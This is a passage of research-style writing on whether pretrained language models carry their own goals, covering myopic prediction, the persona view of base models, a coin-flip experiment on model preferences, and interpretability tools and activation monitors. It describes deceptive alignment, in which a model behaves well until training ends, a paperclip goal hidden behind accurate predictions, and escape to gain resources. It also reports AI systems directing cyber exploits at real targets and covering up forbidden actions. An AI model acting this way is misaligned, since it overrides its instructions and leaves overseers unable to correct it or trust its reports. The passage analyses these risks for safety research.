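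On AXRP, Hubinger described an especially bad case, *deceptive alignment*. An agent trains in mazes with a green arrow at the exit and comes to pursue the arrow instead of the exit. If it also understands that it is in training, and that training will alter it for going to an arrow placed elsewhere, its best strategy is to head for the exit until training ends and pursue arrows afterwards. Such an agent has to care about the future and understand its own situation, neither of which is needed to fit a rule to a prompt.

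### What the prediction loss rewards

Demski saw no reason why a learner inside a text predictor should be any less agentic than one inside a reinforcement-learning system. The bandit task with eleven levers suggests a reason. The trained network gave up some expected reward on its first pull to learn which lever to use for the next four. Training reinforced this behaviour because the network's actions affected what it saw and how much reward it received later in the episode.

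In pretraining, a model's predictions have no such effect, because the next token in its context is always the one the author wrote. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a text is equally likely to turn into a repetitive list or a diary, and that the next word reveals which. The model's loss on each of the ten words after that is 0.1 in a list and 3.0 in a diary. The table gives the expected loss over all eleven words for a model that assigns the list and the diary equal probability, and for one that assigns the list a higher probability because lists are easier to predict.

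| Probabilities for list and diary | The author has already written the text | The text follows a word drawn from the model's own probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 16.2 | 16.2 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 16.7 | 4.2 |

When the text is fixed, the diary still appears half the time whatever the model predicts, so slanting the prediction raises the loss by about 0.5 with no benefit. If the text followed the model's choice, slanting would lower the loss substantially. Wu and colleagues showed that training rewards a transformer for preparing information that helps it predict later words. But training doesn't reward the model for changing which words appear.

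This weakens a scenario from a 2020 forum thread about GPT-N, an imagined successor to GPT-3. One participant suggested that GPT-N could have exactly the objective its developers trained it on and still be disastrous, because it might try to escape its confinement and acquire more resources to predict the next token more accurately. The participant added that this would all have to happen within a single inference step. But a model can affect the world only through its output, so any resources it acquired would come too late to improve that prediction. Seeking resources makes sense only for a predictor whose objective also includes accuracy on later tokens.

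Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) make the same distinction in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. They call a predictor *myopic* if it makes each prediction as accurate as possible and never sacrifices accuracy now to make later predictions easier. They expect that a purely predictive model of this kind would never turn the world into a supercomputer, unless it was predicting an agent that would. Demski had already remarked in an online discussion that a truly myopic question-answering system would not steer the world in a bad direction even if it were misaligned.

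### Goals that training on fixed text cannot tell apart

Training on a fixed dataset doesn't reward a model for influencing later text, but the model could still have that goal. Suppose one model makes each prediction as accurate as it can. A second has the goal of maximising its accuracy over its whole lifetime. A third has the goal of filling the world with paperclips, and predicts well so that training will leave that goal unchanged. If the second and third take into account that they cannot change the training text, all three make the same predictions and have the same loss. Their behaviour might differ only after deployment, when their outputs become part of the text and people act on them.

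Training's other biases, such as its preference for simple functions, would then determine which of the three it finds. Hubinger and colleagues argue that this preference makes prediction one of the safer objectives. They measure a goal's complexity by how much description it needs once a model already understands the world. Predicting text is a very simple goal by that measure, much simpler than satisfying human preferences, because nearly all the difficulty of prediction lies in modelling the world.

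Suppose, using invented figures, that each extra bit needed to describe a goal halves the chance that training finds it. Let the simplest long-term goal take 15 bits, prediction 20 and human preferences 200. The long-term goal is then 32 times as likely as prediction and more than $10^{55}$ times as likely as human preferences. Prediction is therefore a serious competitor to the long-term goal, unlike human preferences, but even on this argument training need not favour prediction over a simple harmful goal.

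Hubinger and colleagues explain a complication by comparing the training data to the output of a camera. A predictor needs some model of how events in the world become web pages and then tokens in its dataset. It also needs a rule for what counts as its data in new situations, such as a future in which nobody is collecting any. A deceptive model doesn't need this rule in its weights, because it can work out at run time which answer best serves its goal. But it needs a "camera" of its own, for instance one that counts paperclips. Hubinger and colleagues think the relative complexity of these cameras will probably determine how likely deception is, and they suggest keeping data collection simple. No one has measured either kind of complexity in the weights of a real network, so the argument is some reason for optimism, but we can't use it to estimate how likely deception is.

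Pretraining also does little to reward a model for understanding its own situation, which deception requires. Hubinger and colleagues do not expect this to last, because such knowledge helps a little in predicting texts about AI laboratories or other AI systems. They also point out that people plan for the long term, so a model that predicts people well will probably contain machinery for long-term planning, which later training could repurpose.

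A model might instead end up pursuing a stand-in for good prediction, such as grammatical correctness. Demski has argued that searching for a distant objective is inefficient without simpler goals along the way, so an inner search would tend to acquire them. Hubinger and colleagues agree that this is plausible early in training, but they expect further training to remove such goals, because prediction itself is simple enough to learn and gives a lower loss.

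Demski left open whether a lack of recurrence makes misalignment less likely. A goal could be stored in the weights, which are the same in every forward pass, so a model would not need recurrence to have one. The lack of recurrence does more to limit how a model could secretly pursue a goal.

### Goals that belong to the characters

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that the goals in a language model's output belong to the characters it imitates. On this view, the model is more like the laws of physics in a simulated world, which have no aims of their own but let the people in that world pursue theirs.

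Demski gave an example that fits this view, although he drew a different lesson from it. If a prompt contains spelling mistakes, GPT-3 continues with more of them. Demski described this as the model hiding its intelligence in small ways. Another participant in the discussion replied that GPT-3 was predicting misspellings rather than making them. If janus is right, the mistakes belong to the imagined author of the text.

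Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a similar example from the base version of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a story the model completed, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants, and he gives her a lukewarm reference. The model needs some representation of David's ambition to write this convincingly, but it need not share it.

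Hubinger and colleagues accept much of janus's view, but they reject the idea that a capable model simulates only one author at a time. What people write depends on their surroundings, so the model has to represent much of the world too. They also expect any competent predictor to be a mesa-optimiser "in some capacity". A model that predicts what will appear on an internet forum tomorrow cannot simulate everything, so it has to choose which parts of the world to model. In making that choice, it would be optimising its own computation.

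An optimiser learned from text might search for an algorithm to help with a prediction and run one that has harmful aims. It might also treat the outside world as another resource for making predictions. Both are conjectures, and a transformer has little room to search through whole algorithms in one forward pass.

A model can be dangerous even if all the goals belong to its characters. People who act on an accurate prediction of what a malicious AI would write face much the same risk as if the model itself were malicious. Hubinger and colleagues worry especially about requests for work of superhuman quality, because a good predictor may assign a high probability to such work coming from an AI.

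### What base models show

There is little direct evidence about the goals of base models, but Marks and colleagues report one relevant experiment. They wrote prompts telling a model that it would get one task if a coin landed heads and another if it landed tails, and ended each prompt just before the result. In one prompt, heads meant working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, which the post-trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes, and tails meant writing a program to poison a city's water supply, which it strongly dislikes. They paired each of five liked tasks with each of five disliked tasks and assigned each pair to the coin both ways, which made 50 prompts.

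The base model typically gave the liked task a probability of about 50 per cent, as we would expect from a predictor with no preference about the outcome. The post-trained model gave it a much higher probability. In the version with the dice, it continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent of the time.

This is good evidence that the base model did not share the assistant's preferences. It is much weaker evidence that the base model had no preferences, because the experimenters took the tasks from a list of the post-trained model's likes and dislikes. To look for a base model's own goals, they would have to vary the outcomes widely and see whether the model favoured any of them regardless of who was speaking. The example of the list and the diary suggests also testing whether a base model gives easy-to-predict continuations a higher probability than their frequency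 in human writing justifies. A myopic predictor should not have this bias.

Further evidence suggests that pretraining teaches models about characters, and that these characters affect how an assistant later behaves. Marks and colleagues cite two studies. Lu and co-workers found a direction in models' activations that separates the assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in the base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Tice and co-workers added descriptions of AI behaviour to the pretraining data, and the finished assistant behaved worse if the descriptions were of bad behaviour and better if they were of good behaviour.

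An assistant can acquire a goal from web text even if the base model has no mesa-objective. When Marks and colleagues started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding its secret goal, the model wrote that the goal was to make paperclips. This goal is a stock example in writing about dangerous AI, and they think it extremely implausible that anything in post-training encouraged it.

### What post-training adds

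Reinforcement learning changes the incentive in the example of the list and the diary. The model now writes the text itself, and the reward typically depends on the whole answer. A first word that makes a good answer more likely is worth choosing even if it is not the most probable word. Influencing later text has no value in pretraining, but reinforcement learning can reward it.

Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that a model remains a predictor after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of its answers determine the reward. It would then be predicting text under an extra condition, such as that the speaker is helpful. They describe two ways this could fail:

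- To predict a helpful agent, a model may already contain an optimiser. Gradient descent could make that optimiser choose the model's outputs directly and discard the rest of the simulation.
- The right kind of helpful agent may take more bits to describe than a simple goal combined with the ability to work out what earns a reward.

Mixing pretraining data into the later training, or penalising departures from the base model's probabilities, might help to prevent the first failure.

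The coin experiment shows that post-training can change more than the assistant's own lines, since the assistant's preferences affected how the model completed the user's unfinished sentence. Marks and colleagues count this against the view that post-trained models are still pure predictors. But these models often behave like base models outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a request for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it continued with the formatting code of a programming notebook, as though the request were a line in that file.

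They also describe how post-training could create a goal that no character has. Suppose developers train a model to keep users engaged. It might learn to try out different characters until one holds the user's attention. The mechanism that selects the characters would then be aiming at engagement, even if none of the characters were. If this mechanism compared characters using an internal measure of engagement, post-training would have produced a mesa-optimiser by the 2019 definition.

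Marks and colleagues did not find that the characters became worse at explaining assistants' behaviour during 2025, although post-training grew considerably that year. They still think much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could produce goals outside any character, since networks starting from random weights have learned superhuman chess and Go by reinforcement learning. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, published in November 2025, Hubinger similarly thought most current language models were fairly well aligned but remained very worried about future ones.

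More serious incidents have happened since then. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Such behaviour looks goal-directed, but it is weak evidence about what pretraining alone produces, because these systems had been through all the training that turns a predictor into an agent.

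### How far present tools can find a mesa-objective

To show that a model has a mesa-objective, researchers would have to find an internal representation that the model uses to rank its options, then change that representation and see whether the model chooses differently. In a text predictor, they would also have to rule out that the representation encodes a character's goal. A tool that detected ambition while the model was writing about a character might be detecting that character's ambition. A goal of the model's own should persist across unrelated texts, including ones in which no character shares it.

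*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a way to translate a model's activations into readable text. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions helped reveal cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. They also helped automated investigators examine a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

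This is useful progress, but the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly require faithful descriptions. The deliberately misaligned model was also an easier case in one respect, because someone knew in advance that it had a problem, whereas nobody knows whether a base model has any objective at all.

The *Jacobian lens*, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey have improved (*Circuits Updates*, 2026), reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. It can reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. But a list of these concepts doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses as a standard for choosing between options.

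A complete account of a network's mechanisms could in principle settle this question, but the leading research groups have moved away from that aim. Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to concentrate on it but now prioritises work that may improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

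Lindsey also sees a growing need for monitors that inspect activations directly, because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such monitors can detect signs that a deployed assistant is concealing something before anyone knows whether the model has a mesa-objective, but they don't settle whether pretrained models have one.
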